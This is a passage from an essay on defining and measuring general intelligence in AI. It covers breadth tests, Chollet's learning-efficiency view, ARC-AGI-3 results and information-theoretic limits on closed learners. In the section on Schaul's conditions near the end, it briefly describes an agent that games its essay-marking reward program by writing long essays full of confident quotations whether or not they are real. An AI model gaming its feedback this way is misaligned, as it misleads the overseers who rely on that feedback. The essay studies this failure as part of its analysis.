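| Speed | say quickly which of two numbers is larger | 3 | 3 | 0–2 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** | **0–3** |

AlphaZero scores zero on most of these tests because it can't take them. Its chess network accepts only chess positions as input, so a tester can't give it a paragraph, a recording or an addition problem.

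AlphaZero's best chance of scoring is in planning, one of the five parts of on-the-spot reasoning. Planning means devising a sequence of actions to reach a goal, and AlphaZero searches through sequences of moves better than any person can. But planning is worth only 1 per cent, and to earn it a system must score at least 90 per cent on each of two tests. One is arranging trips and meetings described in ordinary language, and the other is stacking blocks in a required order. An engineer could encode the blocks as grids and use AlphaZero's algorithm to train a new network for them, but that network would be a different system, and it still couldn't pass the test on trips and meetings.

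A lenient examiner might give AlphaZero the planning point for its chess, and two more points in the speed domain for reacting to one of several stimuli and for comparing two things quickly. AlphaZero could choose a move, or judge which of two positions was better, before a human had taken in the board.

AlphaZero matches GPT-5 only in memory storage, where both score zero. These tests ask a system to recall something at least two days later, in a new session and without external tools, and AlphaZero doesn't remember its previous game. For retrieval, a system must make up answers to fewer than 5 per cent of a set of factual questions. A system that can't answer at all would meet this condition, but Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat such results as necessary for a point, not sufficient, so AlphaZero gets no points for it.

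Combining the chess, shogi and Go networks would not raise the total, because a system can earn the planning point only once. AlphaZero also gets no extra credit for playing better than any human. The score for each ability is deliberately capped so that excellence in one can't make up for weakness in another, which suits a measure of breadth.

The total still depends on how the ten domain scores are combined. Reynolds (2025) asks in *From Checklists to Clusters* whether a system that cannot retain new information could count as generally intelligent, even though equal weighting takes only ten points off its score. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise say that a system scoring 90 per cent overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores with the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative to the simple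 average. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, illustrates how much the choice matters. It would reduce GPT-5's total from 57 per cent to zero, the same as AlphaZero's, because GPT-5 scores zero for storage. That would be too harsh, since the two systems plainly differ in breadth, but it shows that a single total can obscure large differences between domain scores.

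### Faculties and degrees of generality

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published another framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), with Legg again a co-author. It divides general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Like the Levels of AGI scheme, it concerns what a system accomplishes rather than how it does so.

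Testers would give the same unpublished tasks, under the same conditions, to AI systems and a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. For each of the ten faculties, they would calculate the percentage of the sample that a system outperforms, and these percentages would form the system's profile. Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median in all ten would probably do well in many real situations.

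Most people would probably not meet this standard. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median in all of them. The true share is larger because human abilities tend to be correlated, but a system could still be about as capable as a typical person and fall short.

AlphaZero would do badly under this framework too. A chess problem could be one of the tasks for problem solving, but testers would use several kinds of task for each faculty, so one excellent result would count for little. They would also test learning separately from memory and knowledge. Burnell and colleagues list learning among the faculties that have few good tests so far, along with metacognition, attention and social cognition. In a post also called *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public DeepMind competition to develop such tests.

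Profiles like these treat breadth as a matter of degree, whereas the Levels of AGI scheme has only "narrow" and "general". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue for degrees because the effects of an AI agent on society depend on *how* general it is. Their scale has six steps:

| Grade | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| G.0 | no task in any domain |
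| G.1 | one specific task, such as a single game |
| G.2 | a group of closely related tasks, such as board games |
| G.3 | tasks in several domains that need different cognitive abilities |
| G.4 | the majority of human cognitive domains |
| G.5 | all human cognitive tasks |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put AlphaGo at G.1, Waymo's driverless cars at G.2, and ChatGPT-3.5 at G.3. They don't rate AlphaZero, but each of its networks fits G.1.

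A programmer could put all three networks into one program, with a switch that selects the right network for the game. The program would play three board games, so it would seem to qualify for G.2, although none of the networks had learned anything new. The breadth view has no good reason to reject this program, even though it looks like cheating. Burnell and colleagues recommend assessing a system as a whole, including its built-in tools and modules, and point out that the human brain also has specialised parts.

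The trick is harder to repeat higher up the scale. To reach G.4, somebody would have to foresee thousands of tasks, build a training environment for each and write a switch that recognised them all. The program would fail at the first task nobody had foreseen, which is why the requirement to learn new skills matters so much in this view.

### A mind raised in a sealed simulation

AlphaZero is an easy case, because it would fail any reasonable test of breadth. A harder case is a mind that grew up in a closed, simulated world with weather, farms, markets and thousands of inhabitants, all of them AIs. The inhabitants have developed a language, mathematics and songs. In that world, this mind can do almost everything that a well-educated adult can do in ours. It reasons well, remembers past conversations and can talk others out of bad decisions. But no information from our world has entered the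 simulation since it started, so this mind has never encountered a word of English or heard of any event in human history.

An AI that can learn only from its own data in a closed environment would score close to zero on Hendrycks and colleagues' test, because it wouldn't understand the questions. On a test of breadth, it would rank about the same as AlphaZero.

If an interpreter translated the questions and answers, the mind would still lose up to 8 points for science, social science, history and culture. It would also lose 4 for knowledge of English letters and usage, 4 for transcribing English speech, and perhaps 2 because it can't identify huskies and zebras in photographs. If it passed everything else, it would score about 80 per cent, well above GPT-5's 57. This estimate is rough, but an interpreter doesn't improve a mind's reasoning or memory, so a rise from almost nothing to 80 suggests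 that the original test mostly measured contact with our world.

One could argue that this mind lacks only information, not generality. Archimedes would fail too, since he knew no English and could not have described the Cold War, yet it would be absurd to conclude that he was not generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are specific to English and not culturally neutral. They suggest adapting them to other languages and cultures, and the simulated world is just a very distant culture. Burnell and colleagues' framework would be somewhat fairer to its inhabitants, because it treats knowledge of the world as part of memory rather than as a separate domain.

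But there is also a good case that the mind lacks generality. Knowledge is one of the abilities that the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory recognises, and it is hard to separate from the rest. One of the test questions is whether a woman who picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket is likely to know that the crisps inside are mouldy. The question is meant to test reasoning about other people's beliefs, but answering it also requires knowing that the can is sealed and opaque. A mind that knows little about our world will struggle with many such questions. It also couldn't fill in a tax return or advise a patient, and if only capabilities count, it doesn't matter that it never had a chance to learn.

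The example of Archimedes seems decisive about the meaning of "general", because to deny him general intelligence is to confuse it with a modern education. The opposing case is better understood as an argument about usefulness. It is right on that point, since this mind would at first be of little use to an employer.

The mind could be let out, given a few years with books and teachers, and tested again. If it then passed, as an immigrant to a new country might, it had lacked only information. The same lessons wouldn't help AlphaZero's chess network, which has no input for language and no longer learns. A breadth score from a single day can't reveal this enormous difference. François Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence addresses this problem and leads to a different view of generality.

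### Breadth compared with what?

Any claim about breadth depends on a list of tasks, and people have to choose the list. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes this precise by defining the generality of an agent *A* as an average:

G(*A*) = the expected value of Π(τ, *A*; *B*), for tasks τ drawn from a distribution μ

Here Π is the agent's performance on a task, *B* is its budget of computing power, time, data and other resources, and μ is how often each task comes up. Suppose a chess network scores 1 at chess and 0 at everything else, while an adult scores 0.3 at chess and 0.8 at everything else. If 99 per cent of the tasks are chess, the network's generality is 0.99 and the adult's is about 0.31. If 1 per cent are chess, the network's is 0.01 and the adult's is about 0.80, even though neither has changed. Majumdar concludes that calling a system general without specifying the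 tasks is not even false, because the claim has no definite meaning.

Majumdar also shows that a system can stop counting as an AGI after very small changes in the mixture of tasks. For example, if a system must succeed on at least 95 per cent of tasks and succeeds on exactly 95 per cent, making the tasks it fails slightly more common would disqualify it. However, any sharp pass mark has this effect, including the one in a driving test. This is a good reason to prefer profiles and degrees to a pass mark, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do, but it does not make breadth meaningless.

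The No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved for search and optimisation in 1997, gives a stronger form of relativity. It shows that every method does equally well on average unless some problems count for more than others, as they do in Legg and Hutter's measure. For example, suppose someone writes down three digits, each 0 or 1, shows you the first two and asks you to guess the third. If you always guess that the third digit will equal the second, then after 1, 1 you are right if the sequence is 111 and wrong if it is 110. Each of the other three openings also has one ending you guess right and one you guess wrong, so you are right for four of the eight possible sequences. Every other method, including always guessing the opposite, also gets four right. To do better, you need a reason to expect some sequences more than others.

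In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, use the theorem to argue against the idea of AGI. They argue that an AI with limited energy can't be good at an unlimited range of tasks, because its energy per task would shrink towards zero. In their view, humans are not general either. People evolved to be good at what they needed for survival, such as walking and recognising objects, and mistake this for generality because they can't perceive what they are missing.

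Their best example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history. A program running on an ordinary computer can easily beat him. They say Carlsen is therefore bad at chess by any standard that does not start from human ability. If so, it is a mistake to treat human abilities as the model of generality and AlphaZero as a narrow exception.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk reply that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a brain is general because, with enough time, memory and data, it could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to outdo people at anything important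 that people do, and to do useful things that people can't.

Goldfeder and colleagues are right about the limits. The reply from Hassabis and Musk does little to support the breadth view, because it is about what a brain could learn, not what a person can do. But defenders of breadth don't need humans to be good at all possible tasks. Nearly all the problems in the No Free Lunch theorem are patternless, like predicting random digits, and nobody wants an AI for those. The theorem shows that no method is better than the others across every possible problem, but it doesn't rule out one system learning to do accounts, write letters and diagnose engine trouble. The argument from limited energy doesn't rule this out either, because the tasks people do are many but finite, and many of them overlap.

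Human tasks are also a sensible choice of list. Humans are the only agreed example of general intelligence, and people want to know about AGI mainly because of how it would affect human work and life. Many words are relative in this way without being arbitrary. For example, we call a hospital general if it treats most human illnesses, even though it doesn't treat animals. Majumdar's argument is compatible with claims about generality that specify a list of tasks, a measure of performance and a budget. Hendrycks and colleagues supply much of this, with a list that comes from earlier work in psychology. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that fixing the domains in advance prevents anyone from declaring a system general because of the tasks it happens to do well.

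People still have to choose which human tasks to include. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares Hendrycks and colleagues' domains with an earlier psychological list of sixteen broad human abilities, and notes that the domains omit six physical or sensory ones. The earlier list includes touch and smell, which a nurse or a cook might well have kept. The choice makes no difference for AlphaZero, which fails on any list that resembles human life. But it could determine whether the mind in the simulation counts as generally intelligent, because a list drawn up in its own world would make that mind general and most of us narrow.

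## The view that generality is efficiency in learning new tasks

Suppose two people reach the same standard at chess, one after 500 games and the other after 50,000. They would get the same mark on a chess test, but most of us would expect the first person to pick up bridge or bookkeeping faster too. The third view defines generality by this difference in learning. A system is general if it can become skilled at unfamiliar tasks with little knowledge and practice, however few things it can do now.

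The best-known version of this view comes from *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet. Chollet argued that researchers could give an AI almost any level of skill, either by building in prior knowledge, as Stockfish's programmers did when they wrote chess expertise into it by hand, or by giving it enough practice, as AlphaZero's designers did. Either way, the finished program's strength shows little about how well it would learn something else.

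Skill is much better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it, using abilities that also help with learning many other things. A machine may have reached the same level by a method that doesn't help it learn anything else. Chollet concludes that skill at a single task never demonstrates intelligence, unless the task is to learn a broad range of tasks. He argues that the intelligence behind a chess program belongs to the researchers who created it, and that the program is only their product. This is his answer to some AI researchers' complaint that critics change the standard for intelligence whenever a computer masters something difficult. His argument fits Deep Blue better than AlphaZero, which found its own strategy, though it needed a great many games to do so.

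### Chollet's formula

Without its indices, the formula is:

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

The average is taken over a chosen range of tasks and, for each task, over the different courses of training that could bring the system to a required level of skill. *Value* is how much we care about skill at that task. *Priors* are what the system starts with that helps with the task, and *experience* is the relevant new information it receives during training. Both are in the denominator, so a system that needs more of either gets a lower score.

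*Generalization difficulty* is how far the final test goes beyond the training. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, sets out this term:

GD = H(Sol | TrainSol) ÷ H(Sol)

H(Sol) is the length of the shortest program that reaches the required skill in the final test. TrainSol is the shortest program that does as well as possible in training, and H(Sol | TrainSol) is the length of the shortest program that turns TrainSol into a solution to the test. The difficulty is H(Sol | TrainSol) divided by H(Sol). If a solution takes 100 bits and training supplies 90 of them, the difficulty is 0.1. If training supplies only 20, it is 0.8. When the test repeats the training, the difficulty is close to zero, and passing adds almost nothing to the score.

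Chollet measures priors and experience as fractions of H(Sol) too. Imagine three systems that all reach the required level at a task with a difficulty of 0.6:

| | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient learner | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2 |
| System with much more practice | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 ÷ 0.6 = 1 |
| System with expertise built in | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 ÷ 0.6 = 1 |

The three systems would do equally well on a test of skill. But the formula gives the first system twice the score of the others, whether the others got their skill from practice or from their programmers' knowledge.

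Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system. Gurevich, a logician, points out that no program can compute the length H, or even approximate it to within a fixed margin. Like Legg and Hutter's formula, this one also has the weakness that program lengths depend on the programming language. Suppose GD is 1 ÷ 100 in one language, and another language makes both programs a million bits longer. GD is then 1,000,001 ÷ 1,000,100, or almost exactly 1, so a task that was trivial in the first language is almost maximally difficult in the second. Gurevich thinks Chollet's approach doesn't really need this mathematics, which seems right, because researchers can compare how much practice two learners need without measuring any programs. Gurevich also doubts that an idea as broad as intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it.

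### The ladder of generalization

Chollet also ranks systems by how much novelty they can handle. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible continuation is at the bottom. The game presents no situation it wasn't programmed to handle, so it doesn't generalize at all.

The next step is *local generalization*, or handling new examples of a familiar task. A program that learned to tell cats from dogs does this when it labels a photograph it has never seen. *Broad generalization* covers a whole category of related tasks, including situations that the system's creators could not have foreseen, without further human help. A robot that could walk into any kitchen and make a cup of coffee would have it. *Extreme generalization* covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 Chollet said that only humans, and possibly other intelligent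 species, had achieved it. Chollet uses "generality" to mean extreme generalization across the tasks that fit within human experience. Like most defenders of the breadth view, Chollet does not require an AGI to cope with every possible problem.

AlphaZero's chess network has local generalization. Most positions it encounters in the middle of a game are new to it, and it plays them superbly, but they are all chess positions. The learning method is more general but still falls short of broad generalization, because people have to set it up for each new game.

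How new a task is also depends on whose knowledge counts. *System-centric generalization* is the ability to handle situations that the system has not encountered, while *developer-aware generalization* requires that its developers have not encountered them either. Suppose an engineer visits the kitchen the day before the coffee test and programs the kettle's position into the robot. The robot has never been in that kitchen, so its success would count as system-centric generalization. It would not count as developer-aware generalization, because the engineer has seen the kitchen and Chollet in effect treats the engineer as part of the robot.

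Most of the evidence for general learning methods meets only the weaker standard. NetHack was new to the learning rule Disco57, but the researchers who chose it as a test knew the game. Chollet makes a similar criticism of CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. Each level is new to the player but comes from the same generator as the training levels, so good play shows only local generalization.

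### AlphaZero's practice and a human lifetime

AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in training, about 240 times as many as a person would play at ten a day for fifty years, which is a generous estimate even for a dedicated player.

AlphaZero finished far stronger than any human, so a fairer comparison would count only the games it played before reaching the human's level. Even then, it probably needed more games than the human. If it had matched a strong human after a tenth of its training, it would still have played 24 times as many games. To have played no more games than the human, it would have had to reach that level in roughly the first two minutes of a nine-hour run.

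AlphaZero learned much less from each game it played than people do. It also had to learn shogi and Go from scratch, whereas a chess player who takes up shogi already knows what a sacrifice is.

The comparison leaves out what people learn from each other. A strong player has had lessons, read books and studied other people's games, and can learn in an afternoon from a book on endgames what generations of players discovered. AlphaZero had no such help. A million people who played 44 games each would together have played as many games as AlphaZero, and the community that developed chess theory is larger than that. A better comparison would be with two friends on a desert island who have a chess set and the rules, and they might never become very good.

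The comparison also treats self-play as experience, but self-play could equally be called thinking. AlphaZero had the rules, so its practice resembles that of a player who works through variations at home before meeting an opponent. On this view, AlphaZero needed no experience of other players. But the comparison must then include human thinking as well, which makes the gap wider. With 800 simulations per move and about 80 moves per game, AlphaZero's training involved nearly three trillion simulated lines of play. A person who considered one line every second, sixteen hours a day for fifty years, would get through about a billion.

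AlphaZero therefore uses games and computation inefficiently, but it needs extremely little outside information to learn. Chollet's view gives most weight to how quickly a system masters unfamiliar tasks, and a single game that the system's designers had in mind from the start is a poor test of that.

### ARC-AGI-3

Chollet designed a better test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). In the original puzzles, the solver sees three to five pairs of coloured grids, each showing a pattern before and after some change, such as a reflection (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*). The solver has two attempts to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require no language or knowledge of school subjects. They draw on what psychologists call *core knowledge*, which people have at birth or acquire soon after. This is the understanding that the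 world contains objects and that some of them pursue goals, along with the basics of number and geometry.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of small turn-based games. Chollet (2026) describes them as environments without explicit instructions. Players aren't told what the controls do or what the goal is. They have to experiment, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it. When ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, awarded the first ARC-AGI-3 milestone prize, it explained that it keeps some of the games hidden so that nobody can memorise them.

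The score depends on how many actions an AI takes compared with a person playing for the first time. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the original rule for each level:

score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

An AI that needs 20 actions where the person needed 10 scores 25 per cent, and one that needs 100 scores 1 per cent. Finishing faster than the person earns no bonus. Only actions that change the state of the game count, so time spent thinking does not affect the score. The human standard was at first the second-best of ten players, but this proved too strict. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a level where one unlucky early choice could make the best possible result unattainable.

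ARC Prize reports a score of 100 per cent for humans because people have solved all 135 environments without training or instructions. This doesn't mean that every person solved every game. On ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles, panels of people also solved every puzzle, while the average person scored 60 per cent, according to Vahdati and colleagues.

The best score by an AI system at launch was only 0.37 per cent, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and two months later OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July. The table shows the results since then. The September results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December results come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

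| Published | System | Standard setup | With provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7%, at a cost of $26,098 | 99.9%, at a cost of $18,817 |
| 4 December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| 4 December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |
| 4 December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The two setups differ in what the model retains. In the standard one, it carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapter also preserves its reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the standard setup. With both adapter settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels.

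Chollet accepts general-purpose settings available to all of a provider's customers but rejects software built for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. This distinction is sensible. Human players remember why they made their last move, so the adapter scores are probably the fairer comparison with people. Custom software adds its developers' understanding of the games. With such software, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on an environment the software's developers knew and zero on one they didn't, which illustrates the difference between system-centric and developer-aware generalization.

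GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of the levels, about six months after AI had failed almost totally at these games. It wrote down the rules of each game as it discovered them, in a shorthand it had made up.

By then, developers knew the format of the test but not the hidden games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, and did worse than its predecessor when a game combined its rules in an unusual way. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, ARC Prize does not regard a perfect score on the test as proof of AGI, because the games are closed and deterministic, unlike the real world.

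The main difficulty in applying these results to closed learners is that the top models had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing. The games contain no language, but a model that has read thousands of textbooks may well have learned from them how to test a hypothesis or invent a notation. Chollet's formula would count this knowledge as part of the model's priors. ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions and doesn't adjust for what a model knew beforehand, so we can't tell from the scores how well a system would do without human data.

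Vahdati and colleagues describe a much smaller system, CompressARC, which has only 76,000 adjustable numbers and no earlier training. It learns from the puzzle it is solving, by looking for the shortest description that fits the examples, and it solved between 20 and 34 per cent of the original ARC puzzles, depending on the set. So a system can solve some unfamiliar puzzles without having been trained on any text. But these are single puzzles with worked examples, which are much easier than a game with an unknown goal.

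### Learning a new video game

Julian Togelius of New York University and colleagues proposed a more demanding standard in 2026. Under their standard, a general game player should be able to learn a new game in about the time a skilled human takes, perhaps tens of hours, without earlier exposure to the game or massive simulation. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* summarises their case.

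They object to each of the main approaches. Systems that learn by trial and error need millions or billions of plays, and may then fail if the colours or the positions of things on the screen change. Systems that plan ahead, like those for chess and Go, are more general but need a fast and accurate simulation of the game, which few modern video games provide. Language models do well at famous games, often with the help of software written for each game, but do badly at unfamiliar ones.

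Since the ARC-AGI-3 results, the last objection no longer holds, at least for small turn-based games. The results don't show that a language model could learn, in tens of hours, a large new video game with fast action, a long story and hundreds of places to explore. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol has finished Pokémon FireRed, but people have been writing guides to that game for two decades.

The objection to learning by trial and error still applies to AlphaZero, because it learned chess by playing 44 million simulated games on thousands of chips, which the proposed standard forbids. AlphaZero would easily pass if only elapsed time counted, since it needed just nine hours. At ten minutes a game, however, those games would have lasted more than 800 years.

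### The objection from evolution

Defenders of AlphaZero can say that all these comparisons are unfair. A person learning a new game starts with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, which already divides the world into objects and expects other creatures to have goals. AlphaZero started with random numbers. If its practice counts, then so should the practice of every human ancestor who had to judge a distance or outwit a rival, and humans may be the less efficient learners.

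Chollet agrees that humans are not blank slates, and the definition allows for this by including priors. A fair test would therefore give humans and AI the same priors, which is why ARC relies only on core knowledge. Chollet also points out that people handle situations their ancestors never met. Evolution could not have prepared anyone specifically for chess or for driving on a motorway. In the ladder's terms, evolution is the developer of the human mind, and people show developer-aware generalization whenever they learn something that did not exist when their brains evolved.

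This is a good answer about knowledge, though it may seem to miss the deeper objection that evolution also produced the human way of learning, and that the comparison leaves out the vast resources this took. Chollet can accept this. Anyone who says that evolution made people excellent learners agrees that they are excellent learners, and his definition concerns how well a system learns now, however it came to do so.

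If we don't count evolution against humans, we shouldn't count a long education in a simulation against an AI, provided that the education did not prepare it for the particular tasks in the test. An AI could play billions of games and still be highly intelligent by Chollet's definition, if playing them had made it quick to learn a new game. AlphaZero's 44 million games count against it because it was no quicker at learning shogi after playing them.

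### What a closed learner would have to show

An AI that could never learn anything outside its closed environment would not be generally intelligent on this view, because a task that neither it nor its developers know has to come from outside. A player of ARC-AGI-3 learns from the results of its own actions, so an AI could qualify without human examples, learning only from data it generated itself, as long as it was given a new game.

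A closed learner would also have to keep learning after it left its training environment, by changing its weights or by keeping what it had just discovered in memory. AlphaZero's trained networks do neither. Training a new network for each game doesn't solve the problem, because each one has to play millions of matches. A closed learner that had mastered chess would have to become good at shogi within hundreds or thousands of matches, and learn tasks much less like chess with similarly little practice. Some agents trained in simulation have learned to adapt quickly to new tasks, though usually to tasks from the same simulation.

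The mind from the sealed simulation might do well on ARC-AGI-3. It scored almost nothing on the test of breadth because it knew no English or history, but ARC-AGI-3 requires neither. If its world had solid objects, other agents and things to count, it could have acquired core knowledge there. To take the test, it would only need to be able to see the screen and work the controls.

Silver's company could make a strong case for its superlearner in the same way. Somebody outside the company would design a few dozen games in a format the engineers had never seen and find people to play them for the first time. The superlearner would then play the same games while someone counted its moves.

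## What can be learned when no outside data comes in

An argument from information theory seems to rule out Silver's superlearner. The argument is that a closed system can never contain more information than it did at the start, because nothing enters it. No closed system could then become generally intelligent, in any of the three senses, unless its designers had already put the intelligence in.

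### Two theorems against closed learning

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin where you can't see it, and a witness who is right three times out of four tells you how it landed. You can translate the statement, copy it a thousand times or run it through a computer, but your best guess about the coin will still be right only three times out of four. The *data processing inequality* makes this general:

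I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

Here W is a fact about the world, X is the data collected about it, and Y is the result of processing X in any way. The symbol I stands for mutual information, the average number of bits that one thing reveals about another. A perfectly reliable witness would give you 1 bit about the coin. The witness in the example gives you about 0.19 bits, and no processing can raise that figure. A learner that starts with no data about the coin has 0 bits, and it will still have 0 however long it computes in a closed environment.

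A similar theorem uses the length of programs instead of probabilities. K(x) is the length of the shortest program that produces x, as in Legg and Hutter's measure. If f is a program that processes x, then

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where c is a small constant that doesn't depend on x. The proof is simple. One way to produce f(x) is to run the shortest program for x and then run f on the output, so the shortest program for f(x) can't be longer than those two programs plus a few bits to join them.

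By this theorem's measure, AlphaZero's trained network contains hardly more information than the small program that generated it, even though the network has tens of millions of weights. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, and the training algorithm is also a short program. Training involves random choices, but computers usually get their random numbers from a formula and a short starting number. Anyone who had the rules, the algorithm, the formula and the starting number could in principle reproduce the trained network exactly. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that anyone who concludes from this that AlphaZero learned next to nothing is plainly missing something.

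### What limited computing power changes

Finzi and colleagues trace the paradox to an assumption that the learner has unlimited computing power. For such a learner, knowing the rules of chess amounts to knowing how to play perfectly, because it could run *minimax*, a short program that follows every possible line of play to the end of the game and works backwards to find the best move. But a computer that examined a billion positions per second would need about 3 × 10³⁰ years to examine every position in chess.

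A chess learner that doesn't have time to search every line of play needs shortcuts, such as the relative values of the pieces and the signs that a king is in danger. These shortcuts take far more space to write down than the rules do, which is why AlphaZero's network is so much larger than a minimax program. AlphaZero discovered them by computing, and a learner with unlimited computing power wouldn't need them.

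Finzi and colleagues call this kind of information *epiplexity*, short for epistemic complexity. To define it, they consider every program P that can predict some data X within a time limit T, and choose the program that makes this total as small as possible:

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the program's length in bits. The second is the average number of further bits needed to specify the data, given the program's predictions. For the best program, the first term is the data's epiplexity and the second is its *time-bounded entropy*, the part that still looks random. The table illustrates this with invented figures for 1,000 bits of data.

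| Program | Length | Bits left to specify | Total | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 | one second |
| Knows the main patterns | 200 | 500 | 700 | one minute |
| Knows many more patterns | 600 | 300 | 900 | one minute |
| Repeats the process that made the data | 50 | 0 | 50 | a century |

With a one-hour time limit, the program that encodes the main patterns is best, so the epiplexity is 200 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 500 bits. Without a limit, the last program is best and the epiplexity falls to 50 bits. The same data therefore has more structure for a learner with less time.

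The Game of Life, a simulation invented by the mathematician John Conway, illustrates this. Each cell on a grid is either alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. These simple rules produce blocks that stay still, patterns that blink, "gliders" that travel across the grid and "guns" that fire an endless stream of gliders. A fast enough computer can predict the grid a million steps ahead by applying the rules a million times. A slower learner has to recognise the gliders and work out their speed and what happens when they collide, all of which the rules imply but don't state.

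Finzi and colleagues measured something similar to this effect in systems simpler than the Game of Life, though they have not proved that the Game of Life itself meets their formal definition of the effect. They used rows of 64 cells in which each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Each rule can be written as a table of eight bits, so there are 256 possible rules. They trained neural networks of the type used in language models to predict a row's state 48 steps later.

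The networks soon predicted rule 15 perfectly and had nothing more to learn. They made no progress on rule 30, because they couldn't distinguish its results from random data. With rule 54, they kept improving as they got more computing power, and they learned far more structure than from the other two. The three rules are equally short and take the same amount of computation to run, so program length can't explain the difference.

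In a further experiment with rule 54, some networks worked through the intermediate steps instead of giving the answer directly. This strategy was worse with little computing power but suddenly became better above a certain threshold. The measured epiplexity then dropped sharply, probably because the networks had found the short program and no longer needed the shortcuts.

This is a good answer to the argument from program length. The theorem is true, but it is about something different from what people usually mean by learning. By its standard, a mathematician who spends ten years deriving a theorem from the axioms has learned almost nothing. The data processing inequality still applies when W is a fact about the outside world. The result for rule 30 also matters to designers of closed environments, because it shows that a system can compute for a long time and produce nothing that a learner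 can use.

Finzi and colleagues warn that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success at any particular new task, because a network can learn a lot of structure that is irrelevant to that task. They trained networks on a large collection of online chess games in two formats. One gave the moves followed by the final position, and the other gave the final position first, which made the moves harder to predict and raised the epiplexity. After some further training, the networks that had seen the position first were no better than the others at chess puzzles but clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

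### Schaul's conditions for improvement

So a closed system can gain a kind of information, though not every one will. Schaul argues that an agent in a closed system can master any capability its observer wants if it gets good feedback and has broad enough experience and enough memory and computing power.

Feedback has to keep reflecting what the observer wants as the agent improves. For example, an agent that writes essays might get its reward from a program that imitates human markers. At first, better essays get higher marks. Later the agent may discover that the program gives excellent marks to long essays full of confident quotations, whether or not the quotations are real. Reinforcement learning can use feedback to correct an agent's behaviour, but Schaul points out that it can't correct the feedback itself. In a closed system the observer can't correct it either, so the agent's improvement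 depends on how well the designers built the feedback at the start. Even accurate feedback can be too rare, noisy or late for the agent to learn from.

An agent needs broad experience as well as good feedback, because its own choices determine what data it sees. If two copies of a chess program played each other and always opened with the same move, they would become very strong in the resulting positions but might be very weak in others. AlphaZero's designers added random variation to its play for this reason. Even a judge who always ranks good moves above bad ones can't help with a good move that neither player ever tries.

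Schaul worries least about computing power because he expects it to keep growing, so a shortage may be temporary. That is reasonable for many problems but too optimistic for some. In another experiment with rule 30, Finzi and colleagues hid up to five bits of the starting row from the network. The computing power needed to learn the task grew exponentially with the number of hidden bits, as if the network had to try every possible combination of them. At that rate, no computer that anyone is likely to build could learn the task with 100 bits hidden.

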